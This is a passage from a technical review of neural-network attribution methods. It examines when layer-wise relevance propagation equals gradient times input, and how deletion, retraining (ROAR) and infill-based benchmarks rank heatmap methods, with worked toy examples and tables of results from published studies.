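4. For a ReLU, the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The slope of the ReLU has the same two values.
5. The sum in step 3 is therefore the chain rule for ∂f/∂aᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ.
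6. Repeating steps 2 to 5 down to the pixels gives Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input.

Max-pooling layers cause no difficulty, because LRP and the gradient both send everything to the position that held the maximum.

Gradient times input can compute LRP's basic rule without division, so it needs no stabilizer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends it for this reason, since an explicit ε is arbitrary and distorts the result most where the denominator is small. Some researchers have also substituted gradient times input for LRP in experiments. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) did so because its authors knew of no LRP software for graphics processors. A published comparison "with LRP" may therefore be a comparison with a gradient-based method.

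### Where the equivalence fails

Step 4 holds only for ReLU-like units. Ancona and colleagues show that, for any other activation function σ, the epsilon rule with negligible ε still gives the input times a modified gradient, with σ(z)/z replacing the slope of σ at each neuron.

For the tanh function, which passes through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07, so the heatmaps differ, but the ratio never exceeds 1. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has the value 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio grows without bound near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, has the same problem, with a ratio of about 70 and a slope of 0.5 at the same point. On networks for handwritten digits that used sigmoid or softplus units, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated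 the relevance on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful heatmaps. They suspected that these large ratios were the cause. The 2015 networks used ReLUs, so this failure doesn't affect them.

A large ε also breaks the equivalence. For an active ReLU, the ratio in step 4 becomes zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε). With ε = 0.01 and zⱼ = 1, the ratio is 0.99, close to the 1 that the gradient uses. With ε = 100, it is 0.01 when zⱼ = 1 and 0.5 when zⱼ = 100. A large ε therefore turns LRP into a version of gradient times input in which weakly active neurons transmit very little.

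The proof does not cover the alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma rules. Their denominators are not zⱼ, so nothing cancels in step 3. Shrikumar and colleagues described the alpha-beta rule as another remedy for numerical instability, but it also changes the scores where the basic rule is stable, as at neuron h₁ in the two-pixel network.

### Local and global attribution

To show what multiplying by the input does, Ancona and colleagues use a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

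C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, so the final capital is C = 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which ranks the second investment first because an extra dollar there returns almost ten times as much. Gradient times input is (105,000, 10,000), which ranks the first investment first because most of the final capital came from it.

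Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution because it describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. A global attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline, which is zero in this example. "Global" does not mean the explanation covers many inputs.

In a linear model, gradient times input, the epsilon rule with negligible ε, integrated gradients from zero and removing one input at a time all give the same scores. In 2015, Samek and colleagues objected to sensitivity analysis mainly because it shows what would change a classification, not what supports it. This objection applies to local attributions, so it gives no reason to prefer LRP to gradient times input.

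Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixel values in their photographs to run from −1 to 1, so gradient times input gave a score of zero to mid-grey pixels rather than black ones.

### Sensitivity-n

To compare global attributions, Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called Sensitivity-n. A heatmap satisfies it if, for every set S of n features, the scores of the features in S add up to the fall in output when all of them are set to zero:

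Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with S removed), with i running over S

When n is the total number of features, this is the completeness property of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

In the two-pixel network, removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, removing x₂ lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 9. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the heatmap (1, 6), and Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 9. Since 1 + 6 = 7, no heatmap can satisfy both. The table shows how far each method's scores are above or below these drops in output.

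| Method | x₁ alone (fall of 1) | x₂ alone (fall of 6) | Both (fall of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | +2 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule, ε = 1 | +0.35 | −0.5 | −2.15 |
| LRP, gamma rule, γ = 1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Removing one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Gradient times input and three of the LRP rules pass Sensitivity-2 and fail Sensitivity-1. They differ only in how they assign the 2 points that removing one input at a time leaves unexplained. Gradient times input assigns both points to x₁, the z-plus rule assigns both to x₂, and the gamma rule splits them. Sensitivity-n gives no reason to prefer any of these divisions.

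Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear, because one number per feature cannot describe how features act together. They therefore measured how closely each method satisfies the property. For each image and each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the sets' summed scores and the resulting drops in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

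Ancona and colleagues ran their largest test on Inception V3, a deep convolutional network, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs. The network classified 95.9% of them correctly. They compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, the epsilon rule, the removal of one pixel at a time and DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues that compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference image. All except single-pixel removal were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Ancona and colleagues attribute the speckle in these heatmaps to such sign errors.

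The epsilon rule produces unreliable signs, at least on a deep network. This weakens one possible explanation of LRP's lead in 2015, that LRP can rank evidence against the class last. The 2015 networks were shallower, though, and their signs may have been more reliable.

Single-pixel removal did best for small sets of pixels, as its definition would suggest, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. The pattern was the same in a deletion test on a digit network, where removing pixels in the order given by single-pixel removal lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients order lowered it more. Which method does better in a deletion test can therefore depend on how many pixels are removed.

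The experiment cannot confirm or overturn the 2015 ranking. Ancona and colleagues left out plain saliency, because its scores have no sign, and deep Taylor decomposition, because its scores are never negative. They also removed randomly scattered pixels, which may leave an object recognisable, whereas the 2015 test destroyed whole patches in ranked order.

### How much of LRP's lead came from multiplying by the input

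Of the three LRP settings in the 2015 comparison, ε = 0.01 comes closest to gradient times input. ε = 100 reduces the influence of weakly active neurons, and the alpha-beta rule is a different method. Two details complicate even the ε = 0.01 case.

One condition of the proof is that the denominator of the epsilon rule includes the bias. The formula that Samek and colleagues give leaves it out. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2 and a bias of 1. Its value is 2 but its contributions add up to 1, so the ratio in step 4 is 2 instead of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues included the bias, arguing that conservation requires it. Whether the 2015 heatmaps met this condition depends on the software that produced them.

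The other is that both 2015 networks contain local renormalization layers, which divide each neuron's value by an amount that grows with the activity of its neighbours:

yₖ = xₖ / (1 + b·Σᵢ xᵢ²)^c

If two neighbouring neurons each have the value 1, with b = 0.5 and c = 1, the layer outputs 0.5 for both. For each output, gradient times input assigns 0.25 to the corresponding neuron and −0.25 to its neighbour, because a more active neighbour would reduce the output further. These scores add up to 0 rather than to the output of 0.5.

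Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, compared two ways for LRP to handle a local renormalization layer. The first passes all the relevance, 0.5 in the example, to the neuron itself, as gradient times input would if the divisor were constant. The second uses a Taylor expansion to give the neighbours negative relevance. If the 2015 comparison used the first, LRP does not exactly equal gradient times input for the original network, but it does for a network whose divisors stay fixed at their values for that image.

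Newer networks mostly use batch normalization instead. After training, this only rescales and shifts each value by fixed amounts, and *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows how to merge it into a neighbouring layer before applying LRP.

Binder and colleagues, who also ran the 2015 comparison, repeated the deletion test with different LRP settings on about 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places. With the simple treatment of the renormalization layers, ε = 1 did best, followed by ε = 100, ε = 0.01, the alpha-beta rule with β = 1, and the z-plus rule. So ε = 0.01, the setting nearest to gradient times input, beat two rules that are much further from it. It also beat the alpha-beta rule on the small images of CIFAR-10, where the average area under the score curve was 37.1 for ε = 0.01 and 56.1 for the alpha-beta rule (lower is better).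 In the 2015 comparison, however, ε = 0.01 did much worse than ε = 100, which was only slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. The two studies therefore disagree on whether ε = 0.01 beats the alpha-beta rule, but in both, ε = 100 did better than ε = 0.01 under the simple treatment.

If LRP with ε = 0.01 is a fair substitute for gradient times input, LRP's lead over sensitivity analysis has two sources. The gain from sensitivity analysis to ε = 0.01 comes from multiplying the gradient by the pixel value and keeping the sign. The further gain from raising ε comes from damping weakly active neurons, not from multiplying by the input.

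There is also reason to expect the multiplication to help in this test. In a linear model, replacing a pixel x that has weight w with random values averaging m lowers the score by (x − m)·w on average. The 2015 infill had an average brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Samek and colleagues found that the average photograph exceeds 0.55 only at certain pixels. If a network's inputs are measured relative to the average image, m is close to zero and the expected fall is close to x·w, which is the value gradient times input computes. Sensitivity analysis uses only the size of w. Deep networks are not linear, but gradient times input would probably have beaten sensitivity analysis in 2015 as well, though only an experiment could show how much of the gap it would have closed.

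Multiplying by the input can also make a heatmap look better than it is. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. Without noise, the basic LRP heatmap was crisp, partly because the background pixels were zero and so got no relevance. The heatmap deteriorated as the noise grew, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. The researchers judged the heatmaps by eye, so this is weak evidence about faithfulness, but it shows that some of the crispness came from the image, not the network.

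### The case for the other LRP rules

The equivalence is a weak objection to LRP as specialists now use it, with gamma or z-plus rules in the lower layers. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that some backward methods are not gradient methods and have other desirable properties.

One such property is stability. In deep networks, the gradient can vary almost like noise between neighbouring inputs, which is called gradient shattering. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) states that the z-plus rule resists this effect because it normalizes the contributions to each neuron. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues describe LRP as a modified gradient with smoothing built into the layers, so it needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs many.

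Another argument is based on the Shapley value, a standard from game theory. A pixel's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over every order in which the pixels could be added. In the two-pixel network, x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. x₂ adds 8 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is 7. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that the gamma rule with γ = 0 gives noisy heatmaps identical to gradient times input, and that larger values of γ bring the scores closer to Shapley values. In the two-pixel network, the heatmap goes from (3, 6) at γ = 0 to exactly the Shapley values, (2, 7), at γ = 1/3, but increasing γ further moves it away from them towards the z-plus heatmap, (1, 8).

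*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that heatmaps at the input layer located objects poorly when γ was 0.01 or less. They improved at higher values, which the paper attributes to the suppression of negative contributions. Heatmaps close to gradient times input did worst, but a heatmap can locate the object well without being faithful.

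The theoretical case for these rules is weaker. Deep Taylor decomposition, which is supposed to justify the z-plus rule, expands each neuron's relevance around a chosen "root point", and the scores depend on that choice. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved that the method reduces to gradient times input if the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly. If the root points may vary with the input, the theory can justify any heatmap.

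A single neuron is enough to see how much freedom the choice allows. Neuron h₁ computes 3·x₁ − 0.5·x₂, which equals 1 at the image (1, 4). A root point is a point where this sum is zero. Each pixel's score is its weight times its distance from the root point:

- The root point (0, 0) gives the scores (3, −2), as in the basic rule.
- The root point (2/3, 4) gives (1, 0), as in the z-plus rule.
- The root point (1, 6) gives (0, 1), which credits x₂ with the whole value of a neuron that x₂ actually inhibits.

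Deep Taylor decomposition has extra conditions that rule out the last choice for the z-plus rule, but the designer chooses those conditions too. Sixt and Landgraf also found that in a small network many of the root points lay outside the region where the Taylor expansion is valid. The z-plus rule differs from gradient times input, but its theory doesn't show that the difference is an improvement, so that has to be tested by experiment.

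### Theories that cover both kinds of method

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) later brought fourteen methods, including the epsilon and alpha-beta rules, into one framework. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, they divide a network's output into independent effects, which one input has by itself, and interaction effects, which need several inputs together. They prove that each method's attributions are weighted sums of these effects.

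They also propose three principles: an input's independent effect should be attributed entirely to that input, an interaction effect should be attributed only to the inputs involved, and those inputs' shares should add up to the full interaction effect. Shapley values, integrated gradients and one version of DeepLIFT satisfy all three.

In the two-pixel network with a baseline of zero, x₁ alone produces 3 and x₂ alone produces 8. Together they produce 9, so the interaction is −2. Gradient times input assigns the −2 to x₂, the z-plus rule assigns it to x₁, and the Shapley value splits it equally. Removing one pixel at a time assigns the −2 to both pixels, counting it twice. The principles can exclude some heatmaps, but they cannot decide between LRP and gradient times input here, because the first three heatmaps all agree with them. The theory strictly applies only to smooth networks, and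 Deng and colleagues treat it as a source of insight into ReLU networks.

Ancona and colleagues' framework leaves out the alpha-beta rule, which *Playing the Network Backward* covers with two games. In both, two players trace paths backwards from the output towards the pixels. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues, and the turn passes to the opponent when the path goes through a negative weight. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the weight that reaches it on one player's turn minus the weight that reaches it on the other's.

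The games differ in how the players choose the next neuron on a path. In the first, the choice depends only on the sizes of the weights, which gives the gradient. In the second, the players choose at random in proportion to the contributions, which also depend on the image. This gives the alpha-beta family, of which the z-plus rule is the simplest case. In the two-pixel network, a path from the output goes through h₁ to x₁ with probability 1/9, or through h₂ to x₂ with probability 8/9. Multiplying these probabilities by the output, 9, gives the z-plus heatmap, (1, 8).

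The account supports the view that alpha-beta LRP is not equivalent to a gradient, since the two need different games. It does not show that either game correctly describes a network, and the paper acknowledges that other games may give other insights. The exact results for the alpha-beta family hold only for ReLU networks and for transformers with attention patterns held fixed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report the choices behind each heatmap, such as the baseline and the propagation rule. For LRP, a useful report would state the rule and ε for every layer, and how biases and normalization were handled. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether an experiment comparing LRP with gradient times input used a version of LRP that is equivalent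 to gradient times input.

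## Deletion tests that retrain the classifier or change the infill

In a deletion test, the class score may fall because the edited photograph is unlike the training data, rather than because evidence for the class has been removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that classified 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the evidence, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

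The 2015 comparison used the same random noise and the same 9 × 9 squares for every heatmap method, so unfamiliar images alone would not favour any of them. But the test is biased if some heatmaps lead to stranger images than others. A heatmap with scattered high scores creates many small holes with new edges, while one with concentrated scores creates a single large hole. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the fall in the classifier's score in deletion tests partly to isolated pixels and partly to lost information. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which Samek himself co-wrote, acknowledges that unnatural images can make comparisons of heatmap methods misleading.

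### Inpainting instead of noise

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran the deletion test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and filled the deleted regions with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts. They compared LRP, integrated gradients and occlusion analysis, which covers one 32 × 32 patch at a time and scores it by the drop in output. For integrated gradients, they averaged the scores over five random starting images near zero.

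Integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion all lowered the score much faster than a random order. Integrated gradients was by far the fastest at first but then stalled, while LRP and occlusion kept lowering the score until the evidence for the class was gone. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's ordinary pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than ResNet-50's strided convolutions, whose filters skip positions.

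A photograph of a dog lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were removed using integrated gradients, but it still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that the method had created an adversarial example, an image whose content clearly doesn't match the network's output. They count this against integrated gradients because it did not find the whole pattern behind the decision.

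That reading is open to dispute. The network's score did depend on those pixels, and a heatmap is supposed to explain the network, regardless of what a person sees in the picture. A short deletion test would have ranked integrated gradients first. But a small edit can lower the score by exploiting a quirk of the network without removing much evidence, and natural infill does not show whether that happened here. The experiment also left out sensitivity analysis. Most of the review's authors had helped invent LRP.

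### How the infill changes the ranking

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested how much the ranking of methods depends on the infill. They divided 100 ImageNet photographs into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels, and averaged each heatmap within each group. They tried five infills:

- the dataset's mean colour
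- a colour from the same photograph
- pixels from a random training photograph
- simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content

They combined these with four superpixel counts, from 25 to 5,000, and two ResNet-50 networks trained differently, for 40 versions of the test. They also ran each version in reverse, removing the least relevant superpixels first. In that order, a good heatmap keeps the score high for as long as possible.

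The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings with the most relevant superpixels first and 23 with the least relevant first. Blücher and colleagues give four examples:

| Infill | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training photograph | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | LRP, sensitivity analysis, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

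A researcher could pick a version of the test that favours their preferred method. But LRP ranks above sensitivity analysis in all four examples, and only integrated gradients moves between first and last place.

To judge an infill, Blücher and colleagues removed superpixels in random order and averaged the probability that the network still gave the original class. They treat a high average as a sign that the infilled images are reliable. The diffusion model did best. Pixels from other training photographs did badly, although they are natural, because they contradict the rest of the image. The mean colour gave very different results on the two networks. One network stayed confident even when plain patches covered much of the photograph, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to training on heavily altered images. When the average was high, tests that removed the most relevant superpixels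 first produced rankings that agreed with each other.

An infill that put the original pixels back would get the best possible value on this measure while removing nothing. Inpainting comes closer to restoring the original pixels as the superpixels shrink, because neighbouring pixels are so similar. A high value can therefore mean that the edited images are realistic, that little evidence was removed, or both.

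Their remedy for the disagreement is the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

SRG = (area under the curve, least relevant first) − (area under the curve, most relevant first)

If the average class probability is 0.65 in the first order and 0.30 in the second, the SRG is 0.35. A random heatmap has an SRG of zero with any infill. With this measure, the 40 versions produced only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of adjacent and low-ranked methods.

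The final comparison used one ResNet-50 and 25 superpixels. The second column of scores comes from a separate check with the diffusion model and shows how much removing the most relevant superpixels first improves on a random order.

| Method | SRG, simple inpainting | Gain over random, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best version | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.25 | 0.15 |
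| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

LRP therefore still outperforms sensitivity analysis with a more natural infill and a newer network. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Blücher was in the same Berlin research group as Müller, and Vielhaben was at the same institute as Samek. The sample of 100 photographs is also small.

Gradient times input scored surprisingly low on ResNet-50, far worse than sensitivity analysis, even though multiplying the gradient by the input should help in a deletion test on a linear model. Dropping the sign raised its SRG from 0.05 to 0.19, so unreliable signs explain much of the gap. LRP's basic rule gives nearly the same heatmap as gradient times input in such a network, so LRP's score of 0.35 almost certainly comes from its other rules. These results also weaken the idea that LRP won in 2015 simply because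 it multiplies by the pixel value, although the 2015 networks were much shallower.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also removes regions by inpainting with a diffusion model. Its metric separated heatmap methods from a random order more clearly than older metrics did, and ranked the methods quite differently from them, especially on convolutional networks. The metric has to remove patches because single-pixel masks are unlike those the diffusion model was trained on. The paper supports its ranking partly by asking people which of two heatmaps better matched the image and its class, but their answers are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

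### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more expensive remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and use it to compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the edited training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the edited test images. A lower accuracy means a better heatmap.

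The ROAR experiments used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), with five ResNet-50s trained for each condition. The controls were a random order and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

The tests covered the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad computes their variance. The table gives accuracy in per cent after retraining on images that retain a tenth of their original pixels. The last column comes from a companion test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels, so higher accuracy is better there.

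| Method | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 | 65.79 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 | 71.03 |
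| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 | 53.38 |

After retraining, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels in random order. Guided backpropagation had a small advantage when only 10% of the pixels were removed, but lost it at higher fractions. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. Without retraining, the three simple methods had seemed to work well, because accuracy fell steeply for every kind of removal.

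These results are weaker evidence about sensitivity analysis than they appear, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, whereas sensitivity analysis uses its absolute value. They also found that a single squared gradient did slightly better than random in ROAR. Squaring the gradient gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value, so sensitivity analysis does slightly better than random.

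The last column helps to explain why the sign matters. For the plain gradient, both the top tenth and the bottom tenth of the pixels are more useful to a new network than a random tenth. The bottom tenth has the most strongly negative gradients, and those pixels can matter as much as those with strongly positive ones. For squared SmoothGrad, the bottom tenth is almost worthless, but the top tenth is no better than a random tenth. The method is therefore good at finding pixels that a classifier can do without, but not at finding the few that matter most.

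Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP. They chose methods with public code and clear instructions that were easy to apply to ResNet-50. Two later studies of ROAR, one by Rong and colleagues and one by Song and colleagues, also left out LRP. Song's group did include gradient times input, the closest method to LRP in these retraining experiments. ROAR's results on simple gradient methods therefore can't be used to rank LRP, especially the versions with gamma or z-plus rules.

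### Retraining tests a different network

Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. But a new network can learn to use whatever evidence remains. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a copyright tag in the corner, and a faithful heatmap marks that tag. ROAR removes the tag, the new network learns to recognise the horse itself, and accuracy hardly changes. The heatmap then gets a poor score even though it explained the original classifier correctly.

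Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example of the opposite error. Each image has two pixels with random values of 0 or 1, and the correct label is the value of the first pixel. The original heatmap correctly shows which pixel is important to a given network. If it is replaced with a heatmap that always marks the first pixel, ROAR removes that pixel from every image and no new network can recover the label. The replacement therefore gets the best possible score, even though it is the same for every network and contains no information about any of them.

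A similar problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR. Each example has 16 numbers, and only four of them depend on the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first, the worst possible order. The original linear classifier lost accuracy quickly, while retrained classifiers lost none until they started removing the informative numbers. They take this as proof that the ordinary deletion test misjudges a bad ranking.

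But all 16 numbers share a common source of noise:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z determines the label, η is the shared noise, ε is separate noise for each number, and a is zero for the 12 uninformative numbers. A linear classifier can use those 12 to estimate η and cancel it, so it generally gives them nonzero weights. Removing them worsens the original classifier's performance because it relies on them. The ordinary test therefore correctly identified which numbers this classifier uses, which is what a heatmap should show, even though it misidentified which numbers carry information on the label.

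### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn the class from the shape of the removed area, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose two classes differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect heatmap covers the object, so the position of the grey patch reveals the class. The retrained network reaches full accuracy, so ROAR rates the perfect heatmap as useless.

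Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the edited image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy of the retrained network. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the edited image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, the third term is zero and doesn't offset the information leaked by the mask. In the example with two equally common sides, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit, which is enough to identify the class every time.

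The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks from heatmaps, with no image content. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their solution is an infill that hides the mask. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

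missing pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the algorithm solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaging.

This infill made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues compared how eight methods ranked when the most relevant pixels were removed first and when the least relevant were. With a fixed colour and retraining, the rank correlation was −0.01, which means no agreement. With the new infill it rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings. Those with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 for the most relevant first and 0.94 for the least relevant first, compared with 0.15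 and 0.09 for the fixed colour.

Remove and Debias (ROAD) therefore omits retraining. For one method, it took 33 seconds, while ROAR took more than an hour. The study tested only integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three noise-averaged versions of each, so it provides no direct evidence on LRP or sensitivity analysis. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies ROAD to LRP and gradient-based methods on vision transformers.

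### Blurred heatmaps score better

Song and colleagues found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They blurred finished heatmaps with a small filter that had no access to the image or the network. This blurring can't add information about the network, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. They tested two filters on nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal fractions, which gives 81 comparisons for each filter.

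| Test | Better score after taking the local maximum | Better score after Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The likely cause is the shape of the removed regions. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one solid rectangle, though neither pattern used any information about the network. A network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing block. Across heatmap methods, the smoothness of the map accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

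The theorem doesn't rule out that some of the improved scores reflect better rankings. Blurring can't add information, but it can make existing information easier to use, just as averaging several noisy thermometers gives a better estimate of the temperature. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, because they show that shape alone can produce a large effect. They also cast doubt on ROAR's most striking result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels all over the image. A random order of single pixels was therefore too easy a control for the methods that remove solid regions.

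This bias could also affect comparisons between LRP and gradients. LRP tends to mark whole features, while gradient-based maps mark scattered pixels, so a pixel-level ROAR or ROAD test might favour LRP because of the shape of its masks. The 2015 comparison reduced this problem by removing squares of a fixed size, but it did not control how the squares clustered.

### Fine-tuning on single deletions

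Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tried to make the edited images familiar without training a different network for each heatmap method. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide each image into 16 equal patches.
2. Fine-tune an existing ImageNet network for 30 epochs, blanking one random patch in half of the training images.
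3. For each test image, blank each patch in turn and record how far the class score falls.
4. Add up the heatmap's values within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

A score of 1 means the heatmap ranks the patches in the same order as the deletions do. Suppose four patches have falls of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and heatmap sums of 4, 6, 1 and 2. The heatmap reverses the order of the first two patches and of the last two, which gives a correlation of 0.6.

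Because the blank patch is placed at random, its position can't reveal the class. Fine-tuning also changed the network less than ROAR does. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images without their most important patch, it rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that nearly a third of the original drop in accuracy came from the network's unfamiliarity with blank patches.

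Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, with scores from the same test without fine-tuning and from an ordinary deletion test that removes more and more patches. Higher is better in every column, but the scales differ. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based method that produces a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

| Method | Single deletion, fine-tuned | Single deletion, original network | Ordinary deletion test |
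|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

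Fine-tuning moved Grad-CAM from first place to second, but the rankings with and without fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89, so unfamiliar images distort the ranking only moderately for a single deletion. The ordinary deletion test's ranking differs much more from those of the single-deletion tests. It places sensitivity analysis above integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and the single-deletion tests reverse that order.

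The table includes LRP only in a version for transformers, so it has no LRP result for the convolutional networks. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, that version tied for first place with integrated gradients from a noise baseline. On ResNet-50, the basic LRP rule would probably score about as low as gradient times input, but the table gives no basis for estimating how a composite would score.

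Part of the difference between the tests comes from when the heatmap is computed. Most deletion tests, including the 2015 comparison, compute it once, for the intact image, and keep using it after much of the image has been removed. This puts a method at a disadvantage if its scores are accurate only for images close to the original. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the heatmap after every removal, the signed versions of integrated gradients and gradient times input became the best of the methods they compared this way.

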